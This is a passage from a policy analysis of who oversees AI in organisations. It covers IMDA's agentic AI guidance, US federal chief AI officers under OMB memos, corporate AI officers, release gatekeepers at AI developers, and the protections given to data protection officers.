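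In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises organisations that deploy agents. IMDA says that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. Agents can act too fast for anyone to intervene before harm occurs, and people who must approve a constant stream of requests grow tired and stop reading them. An early mistake can also spread because the agent bases its later actions on it, so undoing one step may not be enough.

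IMDA therefore recommends setting limits before launch and requiring human approval only for important actions, such as payments, permanent deletions and others that are hard to reverse. An agent should have access only to the tools and data it needs. IMDA prefers limits that the system enforces to limits that the agent is told to follow. At the benefits office, removing the agent's ability to refuse claims would be a stronger limit than instructing it not to. The agent could still prepare the 200 refusals a day and pass them to caseworkers. At ten minutes per refusal, the caseworkers would need about 33 hours in total each day, half the time needed to approve every action.

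IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, did this for its own IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The AI agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. It isn't used for the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports savings but no error rates, so the example shows that a company can divide the work this way but not whether doing so is safe. A benefits office would also have fewer actions that it could easily undo, since someone whose payment is stopped in February may miss that month's rent even if the payment is restored in March.

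In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026), who runs cyber defence for a small island state, compares human review of every AI decision to the British law of 1865 that made a man with a red flag walk ahead of each motor vehicle. He would instead rely on testing before launch, live monitoring and circuit breakers that halt a system when it goes wrong. But he would keep human review for decisions that seriously affect an individual, and refusing someone's benefits is clearly one of them. He also suggests having a different AI model check the first, which would catch some errors but not those that both models make.

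Limits set in advance don't catch mistakes made within them. If the benefits agent were allowed to request documents, it could send pointless requests to thousands of people without breaking a rule. A circuit breaker could pause it when requests rose well above their usual number, but only if somebody had set the threshold beforehand. IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default when the human supervisor can't be reached, so an agent with an urgent payment to make at midnight would have to wait. The office would need to decide before launch whether that default is right for a claimant with no money for food.

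With agents, the officer's most important work is deciding what the agent may do and what will stop it. That work continues after launch, because a supplier can change an agent with a routine update. IMDA advises organisations to define which changes trigger a new review. If an update lets the benefits agent suspend payments as well as make them, the tests the office ran before launch no longer cover everything the agent can do, so the officer needs to know about the update before anyone installs it.

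## What do chief AI officers in government do?

Almost every US federal agency has had to name a chief AI officer (CAIO) since 2024, under rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as M-24-10, gave the officers two jobs. They had to remove barriers to AI and promote its benefits, inside the agency and in public. They also had to oversee compliance with safeguards, carry out risk assessments where necessary and set up controls to keep the agency from using AI that broke the rules.

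The safeguards applied to AI that affected people's rights or safety. An agency had to test such a system in realistic conditions, assess its likely effects, and have someone who hadn't helped develop it evaluate the results. It also had to train the staff who used the system, including on automation bias. Any agency that hadn't done this by 1 December 2024 had to stop using the system, unless it had an extension or a waiver. One commenter on the draft doubted that the budget office could order agencies to stop using AI, but OMB (2024) replied that its directions were based on the AI in Government Act.

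The Trump administration replaced M-24-10 in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Much of the policy stayed the same, as the Washington think tank Brookings noted in *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies still need a CAIO, and the safeguards now apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as rights, health or access to services. But the new memorandum changed several details that determine how much a CAIO can do.

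| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can decide that a use on OMB's list doesn't need the safeguards | The CAIO, who can't delegate this | An "appropriate" official, who must notify the CAIO in writing; the CAIO can overturn the decision |
| Who can waive a safeguard | The CAIO, who can't delegate this | The same, and the CAIO must confirm each waiver every year |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the CAIO, among other conditions |
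| Telling people when AI leads to a decision against them | Required for AI that affects rights | Not among the minimum safeguards |
| Letting people choose a human instead | Required where practicable, with exceptions such as fraud detection | Not among the minimum safeguards |
| Deadline to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The most important change is probably in who decides whether a system needs safeguards. Under M-24-10, a manager who thought a benefits system shouldn't count as affecting people's rights had to persuade the CAIO. Now the manager may be able to make that decision and send the CAIO the paperwork. The CAIO can still overturn it, but must first notice the problem and then challenge a colleague who thinks the question is settled.

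### What an American CAIO can stop

A CAIO in the US can block AI that hasn't gone through the required procedures, but only advises on its results. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for deciding who can have a benefit. If the benefits office belonged to a federal agency, the agency would therefore have to test the screening software, write an impact assessment, get an independent internal review and monitor the software in use. If it skipped the testing, it would have to stop using the software.

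Under M-25-21, the CAIO can refuse or revoke a waiver, decline to certify a pilot, or overturn a decision that a system isn't high-impact. The agency must then apply the safeguards or stop using the system. The memo gives the CAIO no direct power to shut a system down, but a CAIO who found that nobody had tested the benefits software could use these powers to halt it, at least on paper. If the head of claims resisted, the CAIO could go to the agency's AI governance board. At large agencies, the deputy head or someone of similar rank chairs this board, and the CAIO is the vice-chair.

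The CAIO has much less power if the agency does the tests and the results are bad. The agency might find that 15% of the software's refusals are wrong and record this in the impact assessment, and the independent reviewer might object. The head of claims could then sign a statement accepting the risk. OMB encourages agencies to give this responsibility to whoever is accountable for the programme's results, and at the benefits office that person also wants a shorter queue. The agency must have a plan to discontinue a system that isn't performing at an "appropriate level", and must stop using it if proper mitigation is impossible. But OMB sets no maximum error rate, and doesn't give the CAIO the power to decide what is appropriate.

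M-24-10 was somewhat firmer. Agencies were not supposed to use a system unless tests showed that it would deliver its expected benefits and that they had sufficiently reduced its risks. The memorandum didn't set an error rate either, but a CAIO who objected to the 15% could at least have pointed to a test that the software had failed.

Neither memorandum lets a CAIO reverse a particular refusal. M-25-21 requires agencies to offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and lets them use their existing appeals process, so a claimant would normally deal with a caseworker or an appeals official. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't rely on it in court to make the agency do the tests. Both memoranda exclude software that only follows rules written by people, which means an American version of Robodebt might have fallen outside the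 CAIO's remit.

### The deadline of April 2026

After the deadline passed, reporters from the trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. In the resulting article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems, including tools that help with colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to a pre-deployment stage. NASA said it had removed noncompliant uses, though it hadn't finished the independent review of its one high-impact system.

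These withdrawals are the best evidence that the American rules can stop a system. They are weaker evidence that CAIOs can, because FedScoop doesn't report who made the decisions. A CAIO may have insisted, or a manager may have dropped a tool that hardly anyone used. The threat of having to stop on a fixed date may have mattered more than either. It is also unclear whether the withdrawn systems were doing any harm. If one of the VA's four tools was helping doctors, patients may be worse off without it.

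Other agencies instead decided that some of their systems were no longer high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for an AI system for managing records, and the Department of Energy did it for two of Microsoft's Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These decisions may well have been correct, since software that helps someone draft an email is rarely the main basis for a decision about anybody's rights. But an agency could also reclassify a benefits system to avoid testing it.

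Several departments neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory of their AI systems. One was the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. DHS had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept the shutdown as an excuse, because agencies had known about the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said agencies had had two years to prepare for many of the safeguards, which dated from M-24-10.

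### Few waivers, many ways around them

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires agencies to report the waivers they grant. They have granted very few. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, whose CAIO had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. But the department lists the tool as not high-impact, in which case it wouldn't have needed a waiver.

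The low number might mean that agencies are following the rules, but a waiver also takes a lot of work. The CAIO has to show, with a risk assessment of that particular system, that the safeguard would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The CAIO must then report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. A manager who wanted to avoid testing would find it much easier to have the system classified as not high-impact. For a system on OMB's list, an official has to document that decision and notify the CAIO, and the agency has to publish a summary.

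Agencies differ widely in the share of their AI uses that they label high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave that label to two of its nearly 450 uses, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The share was 23% at DHS, 36% at the Justice Department and 59% at the VA. At DHS's rate, HHS would have about 100 high-impact uses.

Agencies do different work, so the comparison doesn't prove that HHS got its labels wrong, and FedScoop doesn't claim that it does. However, HHS also removed the stricter label from the few uses that had it the year before. One of them analyses border data about the parents or guardians of children separated from their families, where a mistake could be very serious. The department's CAIO could restore the label at any time, and M-25-21 doesn't require anyone else's permission.

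Agencies may next test the limits of the definition in hiring. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for federal hiring decisions, including pre-employment screening. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that tools that "support" evaluating applicants probably don't need the extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). This would be reasonable if recruiters treated the AI's recommendation as one opinion among several. But they may simply follow it, as many people did in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment. A CAIO would need to watch recruiters at work to know which was happening.

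Agencies also differ in how freely their CAIOs can grant waivers. The National Archives allows its CAIO to do so only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a clear written determination, according to the National Law Review. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported in October that DHS's new policy lets its CAIO waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, even for prohibited uses. Experts were alarmed, understandably, because OMB's waivers let an agency skip a safeguard for a particular system, whereas the DHS policy lets one official permit uses that the department has prohibited.

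### What the inventories and audits measure

CAIOs maintain their agencies' inventories of AI uses, which have grown quickly. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* gives a similar total for 41 agencies but a rise of 69%, which implies about 2,140 uses in 2024 rather than 1,757.

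Part of the growth comes from better reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 mainly because it began to include research projects, according to a spokeswoman cited in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventories leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings adds that agencies report their own uses and that some offices are unsure what to include. Agencies had retired about 9% of the uses in the 2025 inventory, but a retired system might have been dangerous, useless or out of date.

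Agencies have also been uneven in publishing their plans for complying with M-25-21, which were due by the end of September 2025. FedScoop found roughly 20 plans and 14 AI strategies across 22 agencies.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recommends in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that agencies collect lessons from past AI purchases and apply them to new ones. GAO has also criticised OMB for not fully addressing privacy risks in its guidance, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*. Neither audit shows whether agencies with a strong CAIO make fewer bad decisions than those with a weak one. GAO could find out by checking the test results of systems that CAIOs delayed or restricted, and comparing those systems with similar ones that went ahead.

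It would also help to know how long CAIOs stay and how many have another job. Agencies must tell OMB within 30 days when a CAIO changes or the post falls vacant, so OMB could publish turnover figures. M-25-21 allows a chief information officer or chief data officer to also be the CAIO if they have significant expertise in AI. M-24-10 allowed this too, but at large agencies it required AI "specifically", rather than data or IT in general, to be a primary part of the role. M-25-21 dropped that condition.

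### Promotion and restraint in one job

Suppose the benefits agency's CAIO promises the deputy secretary in January that the new software will halve the queue. In March, tests show that 15% of its refusals are wrong. The CAIO should press the agency to hold back the software after spending months promoting it. Even an honest CAIO might decide that the errors were an early problem the agency could fix after launch. It would be even harder to recommend stopping if the CAIO was also the chief information officer who bought the software.

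There is a decent argument for making one officer responsible for both adoption and safety. Managers tend to avoid an official who can only delay them, so that official hears about a project after the contract is signed. A CAIO who can help them get data and money will probably hear much earlier, when the design is still easy to change. Combining the jobs also gives the officer a reason to weigh the harm of delaying a good system against the harm of launching a bad one.

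In practice, though, the benefits of adoption are easier to see than the harms. A shorter queue appears in next month's figures, and each new system adds one to the inventory. But a claimant who wrongly loses her rent money may not appeal, and an appeal may take months. OMB also wants CAIOs to "champion" their agency's AI goals and wants agencies to cut bureaucratic requirements. A CAIO who blocks a system has to explain the delay straight away, while one who lets a bad system through may have moved to another job before anybody notices. The public summaries of waivers and the independent reviews let other people see how the CAIO is using the power to restrain AI, but the reviewer works for the same agency and the CAIO sets up the review process.

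Staff cuts make the conflict worse. In October 2026, a technology official at the Department of Agriculture said keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Human oversight is one of the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. If an agency has too few people to provide it, the CAIO can press for the system to stop or waive the requirement on the grounds that it would unacceptably impede critical operations. A waiver becomes easier to justify as the staff shrinks, because the agency depends more on the software. The benefits office with only 40 caseworkers left could make a strong case for a waiver, even though its claimants would have the most reason to want human oversight.

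### Australia divides the work

Australia's federal government gives the two jobs to different posts. Its agencies had to name a CAIO from July 2026, and 104 of the 106 did so on time. The CAIO's job is to encourage the agency to use AI, and the government has described the role as an answer to fear, uncertainty and doubt. A separate accountable official answers for how the agency carries out the government's policy on responsible AI.

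Some of that fear is surely misplaced, and an agency that never tries anything new also fails its claimants. But the description treats doubt mainly as an obstacle. Reassurance would have been the wrong response to the compliance officer who complained about Robodebt, because the complaint was correct.

Dividing the posts solves part of the American problem. The CAIO can promote AI without also claiming to be its neutral judge, and the accountable official doesn't have to justify a low number of AI projects. But the division doesn't appear to give either of them a veto. Older guidance in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Adoption of AI in the public sector*, which dates from around the time of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, leaves responsibility for AI-assisted decisions with the existing "business owners" and decision makers. They must understand what goes into the system and what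 comes out, and IT specialists don't take over their responsibility.

If the benefits office were in Canberra, the head of claims would therefore probably decide whether to suspend the software. The CAIO could advise on fixing it and the accountable official could ask whether the office had followed the policy, but a caseworker or an appeal would still have to reverse each refusal. The guidance sensibly recommends, as an example, that a human decide before any potentially negative outcome for a citizen. It also recommends that governance bodies be able to report to the head of the agency, which would give a worried official another place to raise concerns if the head of claims wouldn't listen.

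There is also a concern that agencies are giving the CAIO post to existing staff on top of their other work. An agency can meet the deadline by giving a busy chief information officer a second title. The figure of 104 out of 106 therefore has the same weakness as SHERPA's criteria for success, because it is very weak evidence about whether any of the officers has changed a decision. If the accountable official is equally busy, the agency could have two officers for AI who both lack the time to read a test report.

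### New South Wales and other governments

New South Wales considered CAIOs before the federal government did. In 2024 a parliamentary inquiry into AI recommended one for the state and others in its departments. In 2025 the state created an Office for AI within its Department of Customer Service. A central office can employ specialists that a small department couldn't afford, and can warn one department about a fault that another has found. But, like a national regulator, it is further from the departments' daily work.

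New South Wales also has an assurance framework, which the Digital Transformation Agency says helps agencies identify the risks of their own projects. This is useful before launch, but an agency that assesses itself can make the same excuses as the head of claims. The Office for AI would need the power to refuse projects as well as advise on them to do what the inquiry's CAIOs might have done with a veto.

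In Japan, as in the United States, CAIOs both promote AI and manage its risks. Guidelines that Japan's Digital Agency issued in May 2025 give each ministry's CAIO both roles for generative AI, and ministries can take high-risk projects to an expert board for advice. Dubai named 22 CAIOs in 2024 and presented them mainly as a way to speed up the adoption of AI. A resident of Dubai can't tell from the title whether those officers can also reverse an automated decision.

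## What do chief AI officers in companies do?

No law requires companies to appoint chief AI officers (CAIOs), and those that do mainly want to get more value out of AI. CAIOs in American federal agencies have to both promote AI and restrain it. Most company CAIOs are clearly responsible for promoting it, but the duty to restrain it is often vague or belongs to somebody else.

### How common is the post?

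According to IBM (2026), 76% of the organisations it surveyed have a chief AI officer (CAIO), up from 26% in 2025. The 26% comes from a survey of a different group of companies, so the two figures don't show that half of companies created the post in about a year.

For that earlier survey, reported in IBM Institute for Business Value's *Solving the AI ROI puzzle* (2025), researchers contacted more than 2,300 organisations in early 2025 to find CAIOs to question. Respondents included "equivalents" and heads of AI for a single business unit or region. The 76% comes from IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), which surveyed 2,000 chief executives and other top leaders, mostly at very large organisations. The organisations' median annual revenue or budget was $5.8 billion, and nearly four in five were publicly traded. IBM sells AI software and consulting, and *Rewiring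 the C-suite* tells chief executives without a CAIO to "appoint one now".

A stricter count gives a very different result. *Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in the C-Suite* (Schmitt, 2024), whose data now run to August 2026, searched a database of directors and senior managers for job titles that mention AI.

| Count | Who was covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, early 2025 | More than 2,300 organisations | The organisation said it had a CAIO | 26% |
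| IBM, early 2026 | 2,000 chief executives and equivalents | The chief executive said there was a CAIO | 76% |
| Schmitt, US firms | 6,801 firms, 2016–2025 | First chief-level title that mentions AI | 70 appointments, about 1% of firms |
| Schmitt, worldwide | Organisations in the database, August 2026 | A current chief-level title that mentions AI | 258 organisations |

Company size explains part of the gap. In Schmitt's data, the odds of an appointment roughly triple when a firm is ten times larger, and IBM surveyed large organisations. But tripling 1% gives only about 3%, far below 76%. Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as a CAIO. If a company's chief information officer has taken on AI, the chief executive might reasonably tell IBM that the company has a CAIO, but Schmitt would find no job title that mentions AI. The share of large companies with a separate executive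 for AI is probably well above 1% and well below 76%.

Schmitt also tested a claim in Forbes that these posts often dissolve within two years. Schmitt's estimate of the median stay is about 37 months for someone who is only a CAIO, and 48 months for someone who combines AI with another field, such as data. These estimates are uncertain because most of the appointments are recent. They include the roughly three-quarters of appointees who were still in the job. Leaving them out gives a median of 16 months, which fits the Forbes claim but understates how long people typically stay. Of 310 organisations that had appointed a chief-level AI executive, 52 no longer showed one in August 2026, although some may have been slow to report a successor.

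### What companies hire them to do

In 2023 JPMorgan Chase made Teresa Heitsenrether its chief data and analytics officer, gave her a seat on its operating committee and put her in charge of adopting AI across the bank. Schmitt's search would probably miss her because her title doesn't mention AI. Morgan Stanley named Jeff McMillan head of firmwide AI in 2024, responsible for strategy and governance. Daniel Hulme, the CAIO of the advertising group WPP, told the IBM Institute for Business Value that his job is to make the company "objectively, measurably better than our competitors".

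Hulme's description is closer to the norm. Schmitt read 141 announcements of AI executives' appointments and found that 83% mentioned creating value, 72% coordinating AI across the organisation and 70% strategy. Only 23% mentioned governance or risk, even under a broad definition that included ethics, oversight and compliance. These announcements are partly advertising to investors, so they may understate some executives' work on risk. But the CAIOs in IBM's 2025 survey also gave ethics and governance a low priority. The IBM Institute for Business Value acknowledges that companies may not see these issues as the CAIO's direct responsibility, but it advises chief executives to make the CAIO accountable for ethical AI.

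Of the four tasks proposed for an AI officer, company CAIOs come closest to performing the task of deciding on deployment, because they often decide which projects get money. The staff who handle individual cases still review them. CAIOs monitor systems, but one whose goal is a return on investment will mostly look at how many people use a system and what it saves. A recruitment firm's CAIO could see that shortlisting takes a tenth of the time it used to without ever seeing how many women the software rejected. It is also unclear who answers for a failure if the CAIO chose the software and the head of recruitment used it.

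This division of labour can work in a bank, where a model validator can argue for waiting when the CAIO wants to launch. If a recruitment firm has a CAIO but no validator, nobody there has the job of arguing for waiting.

### The case for a CAIO

Suppose software that ranks CVs saves one division of the recruitment firm £300,000 a year, but each year there is a 20% chance that it leads to a discrimination claim costing £2 million, which head office would pay. The expected cost of claims is £400,000 a year, so the software loses the firm an average of £100,000 a year. The head of the division still has a financial incentive to use it, because their bonus depends on the division's profit.

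This is central to Schmitt's argument for a dedicated CAIO. The team that runs an AI project gets the benefits, while the whole company bears the losses from a failure, so each team spends too little on preventing failures. An executive who answers for the whole company's AI has a reason to consider both the benefits and the losses. The chief technology officer, the lawyers and the head of data each control part of the decision, so it may stall or be made by whoever acts first. Because an AI system's performance can change after launch, someone also has to keep monitoring it.

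This is a good argument, but it supports having a CAIO only if the employer judges them on the £400,000 as well as the £300,000. If the recruitment firm pays its CAIO by the number of projects launched, the CAIO has the same incentive as the head of the division, and more influence. Schmitt finds it telling that governance is the function that best justifies a separate post but the one companies mention least when filling it.

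IBM argues more simply that companies with a CAIO earn more from AI. Its 2025 survey found that they had a 10% greater return on AI spending, and IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer* gives 5% for 2026. Neither figure shows that the CAIO caused the difference. A company that already uses AI well may be more likely to appoint one, and the IBM Institute for Business Value itself cautions that its 2026 findings are associations, not causal. The returns may also be hard to measure, as 68% of the CAIOs surveyed in 2025 said they start AI projects even when they can't assess the effects. Serious Insights' *Rewiring the C-Suite Is Not Enough* criticizes the 2026 study more generally for treating executives' expectations as evidence. For example, every chief executive with a CAIO expected the CAIO's influence to grow by 2030, but the chief executives surveyed expected the same of every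 other senior post.

Even a reliable figure for returns wouldn't show whether a chief AI officer prevents harm, because discriminatory software can earn an excellent return for years if none of the rejected applicants discovers the discrimination.

### Accountability without authority

Many CAIOs lack the means to do what their title suggests. In the 2025 survey, only 61% said they controlled their organisation's AI budget and 57% said they reported to the chief executive or the board, according to IBM Institute for Business Value's *Chief AI Officers cut through complexity to create new paths to value*. The average CAIO had a team of five, while a typical organisation used 11 generative AI models, each of which might serve dozens of purposes.

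Schmitt argues that a CAIO needs a place in the top management team, a budget and formal rights to make decisions about AI. Without them, creating the post may make things worse. If the technology, legal and data chiefs already disagree about who can approve a system, a CAIO with no authority becomes a fourth person to consult, and everyone else may assume that the CAIO has dealt with the risks. Schmitt has not yet tested this prediction, because job titles don't show which decisions a person can make. He finds that only about 10% of dedicated CAIO posts carry board-level seniority.

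IBM advises giving the CAIO authority over AI priorities, standards and "funding gates", the points at which a project needs approval for more money, but leaving managers responsible for business results. The CAIO could then stop projects. At the recruitment firm, the CAIO could withhold the next £50,000 until the supplier had tested the software on men's and women's CVs. This power would weaken after launch, when the software had passed its last gate and the division was paying for it out of its own budget. To preserve the CAIO's power, the firm would need a standard allowing the CAIO to suspend a system that failed later tests.

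Such a CAIO would also have to be willing to use the power. The IBM Institute for Business Value counts it as a success that CAIOs who run AI centrally move twice as many pilots into full use, but some pilots should fail.

### Ethics officers and risk officers

An AI ethics officer looks for ways a company's AI could harm people, including people who aren't its customers. An AI risk officer looks for ways it could cost the company money, break the law or damage the company's reputation. They often agree, because a problem such as biased hiring software is both unfair and likely to lead to a lawsuit. They may disagree when the people harmed can't sue or don't know that software was involved. Either officer can do the job well in a year when the company launches no products.

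Some technology companies created ethics posts well before CAIOs became common. Salesforce, which makes business software, named Paula Goldman its first chief ethical and humane use officer in 2018. People in these posts can review products before release, test them for bias and write rules on how customers may use them.

Twitter had a team that did the last of these. In 2021 the team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, published a test of the software that cropped users' photos, after users had complained that it preferred white faces. The team found that the software modestly favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter had already begun to show ordinary photos uncropped on phones, which took the decision away from the algorithm, and Chowdhury concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. In November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company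 laid off almost the whole team.

Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank more gradually. It had about 30 people in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023). An executive had told the team there was great pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules, but lost people whose job was to help product designers apply them.

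Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed people who do this work at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), and describe three obstacles that make such posts fragile. Companies organise their work around product launches, so people see an objection as a delay. Companies also reward measurable results, and prevented harms are hard to measure. Finally, they reorganise often, which breaks up the personal relationships that ethics staff rely on because they have little formal power. An ethics officer may spend a year persuading a product manager to test for bias and then have to start again with the manager's replacement.

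Risk officers can overcome the second obstacle more easily because they can estimate what a failure would cost. A talk about fairness may not persuade the recruitment firm's director, but an expected loss of £400,000 probably would. This works only for harms that cost the company money. If rejected applicants almost never sue, the chance of a claim might be 2% instead of 20%. The expected loss would then fall to £40,000, and an honest risk officer would have to report that the software makes money, even though the applicants would be no better off. An ethics officer would still object, but the objection would matter only if the officer had some power over the launch.

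### Who can hold back a new AI model?

Some AI developers have a post or committee with a formal role in deciding whether to release a model. The best-known post is the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The title comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons.

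The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in 2025 gave the officer an unusually strong position. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's abilities and safeguards were acceptable for release, so on paper the chief executive couldn't make the decision alone. They also had to inform the board before going ahead. The company committed to keeping the post and to letting staff report problems to the officer anonymously.

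In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Few people could understand the test results better, and the chief executive would find him hard to ignore. But he was also helping to build the models he had to judge, like an agency CAIO who has to judge software they bought.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the 2025 rules show how such a post can work but may not describe what its holder can decide today. Since the rewrite, the company has published Risk Reports, which explain why it continues to develop and deploy its models. Its decisions sometimes depend partly on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. A dangerous model might add little if a competitor has already released a similar one. If every developer used this argument, it could justify almost any release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*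 reports that when Anthropic relies on it, the officer and the chief executive can't decide alone and need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust chooses some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company.

Under changes made in April 2026, the Trust can ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects (Anthropic, 2026). A second opinion from outside is much more useful when test results are unclear, because the decision then depends on the officer's judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that such judgments were becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like.

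OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives a comparable job to a committee, the Safety Advisory Group. The group assesses risks and makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse that decision. The group is therefore an adviser, while Anthropic's officer in 2025 was closer to a gatekeeper. A committee is harder to pressure than one person, but the chief executive can overrule this one.

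All these powers come from policies that the companies wrote themselves and can change, so a company could weaken its officer's powers in the next version. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, five of them since February. Some of the changes increased scrutiny, such as the Trust's new powers, and a policy on a subject this new should change as people learn more.

A release officer at a developer also can't replace an AI officer at a deployer. Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophes, and a model could pass every test for biological weapons and still rank women's CVs below men's. The recruitment firm that uses the model would need somebody to count how many women and men get shortlisted.

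## Who would the officer answer to, and who would protect the officer?

Suppose the AI officer at the benefits office finds the wages fault and stops the software from recommending refusals. Two days later, 400 claims that it would have refused are waiting for a caseworker, and the director wants the software back on. What happens next depends largely on who employs the officer. The officer could be an ordinary employee, an employee with legal protection, or an outsider shared by several organisations or employed by a regulator.

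| Position | What the officer can see | Main pressure | Who can overrule the officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | Daily work, as far as managers allow | Pay, promotion and dismissal | Any senior manager |
| Employee with legal protection | Daily work, with a legal right to be involved | Small budgets and conflicting duties | The director |
| Officer shared between organisations | Part of each organisation's work | Lack of time; contracts that may not be renewed | Each organisation's director |
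| Officer employed by a regulator | Records and whatever the officer notices on site | The regulator's own managers | The regulator, or a court |

Most company CAIOs are ordinary employees, and clause 4 of Lord Holmes's bill would have allowed its officers to be employees too. An officer who reports to the head of claims has to persuade a manager whose queue has just grown by 400. That manager can leave the officer out of the next project meeting without ever having to threaten them.

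### What the law gives a data protection officer

The data protection officer (DPO), the post on which SHERPA modelled its ethics officer, is the best test of whether legal protection helps. More than 700,000 organisations had registered a DPO by 2023, according to research cited in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators.

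Article 37 of the GDPR requires every public authority, except courts acting as courts, to have a data protection officer (DPO). Organisations must also have one if their core business involves monitoring people, or handling sensitive information such as health records, on a large scale. The DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice, and can be an employee or a contractor.

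Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the DPO in good time in every issue about personal data and to provide the resources to do the job. The organisation can't instruct the DPO on how to carry out the DPO's tasks, for example by ordering the DPO to conclude that the benefits software is lawful. It also can't dismiss or penalise the DPO for doing the job. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interests.

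The DPO's tasks under Article 39 include advising the organisation, monitoring whether it follows the law, and acting as the regulator's contact. None of the three articles gives the DPO a veto. At the benefits office, the DPO could tell the director that the software was misreading wage records, and the director could leave it running. The DPO could then go to the regulator, which can order an organisation to stop using personal data in a particular way. That could take months, and the claimants would still have to pay rent in the meantime.

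Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, but the last Conservative government tried to replace the DPO with a "senior responsible individual" from each organisation's senior management. Its bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election. At the benefits office, a senior manager could have ordered the software company to fix the fault, which a DPO can't do. But that manager might also have been the person who bought the software.

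### The works council chair at X-FAB

A dispute at X-FAB, a German chipmaker, tested both the protection and the ban on conflicting duties. An employee whom the court calls FC chaired the works council, which represents staff to management. In 2015 X-FAB and related companies also made him their DPO. Two years later they removed him from that post at the request of the data protection authority in Thuringia, and he sued to get it back.

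German law lets an employer remove a compulsory DPO only for "just cause", even when the reason has nothing to do with the DPO's work. In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that countries may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, but can't make an employer keep a DPO who is no longer qualified or independent. A conflict of interests may exist if the DPO's other duties involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data, because the DPO has to review those independently. The CJEU left the facts to the German judges, and the Federal Labour Court ruled against the DPO in June 2023.

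By this test, an AI officer who chose the benefits software couldn't also be its independent reviewer, and a government CAIO with a duty to promote AI would be in a similar position. The ruling also makes it harder to copy the DPO model and add a veto. An officer who decided that the software could recommend payments but not refusals would have helped to design how the office handles claims, and would later have to judge that design. A power only to stop the software would probably fit the ruling better, but it would leave the officer with no compromise to offer the director.

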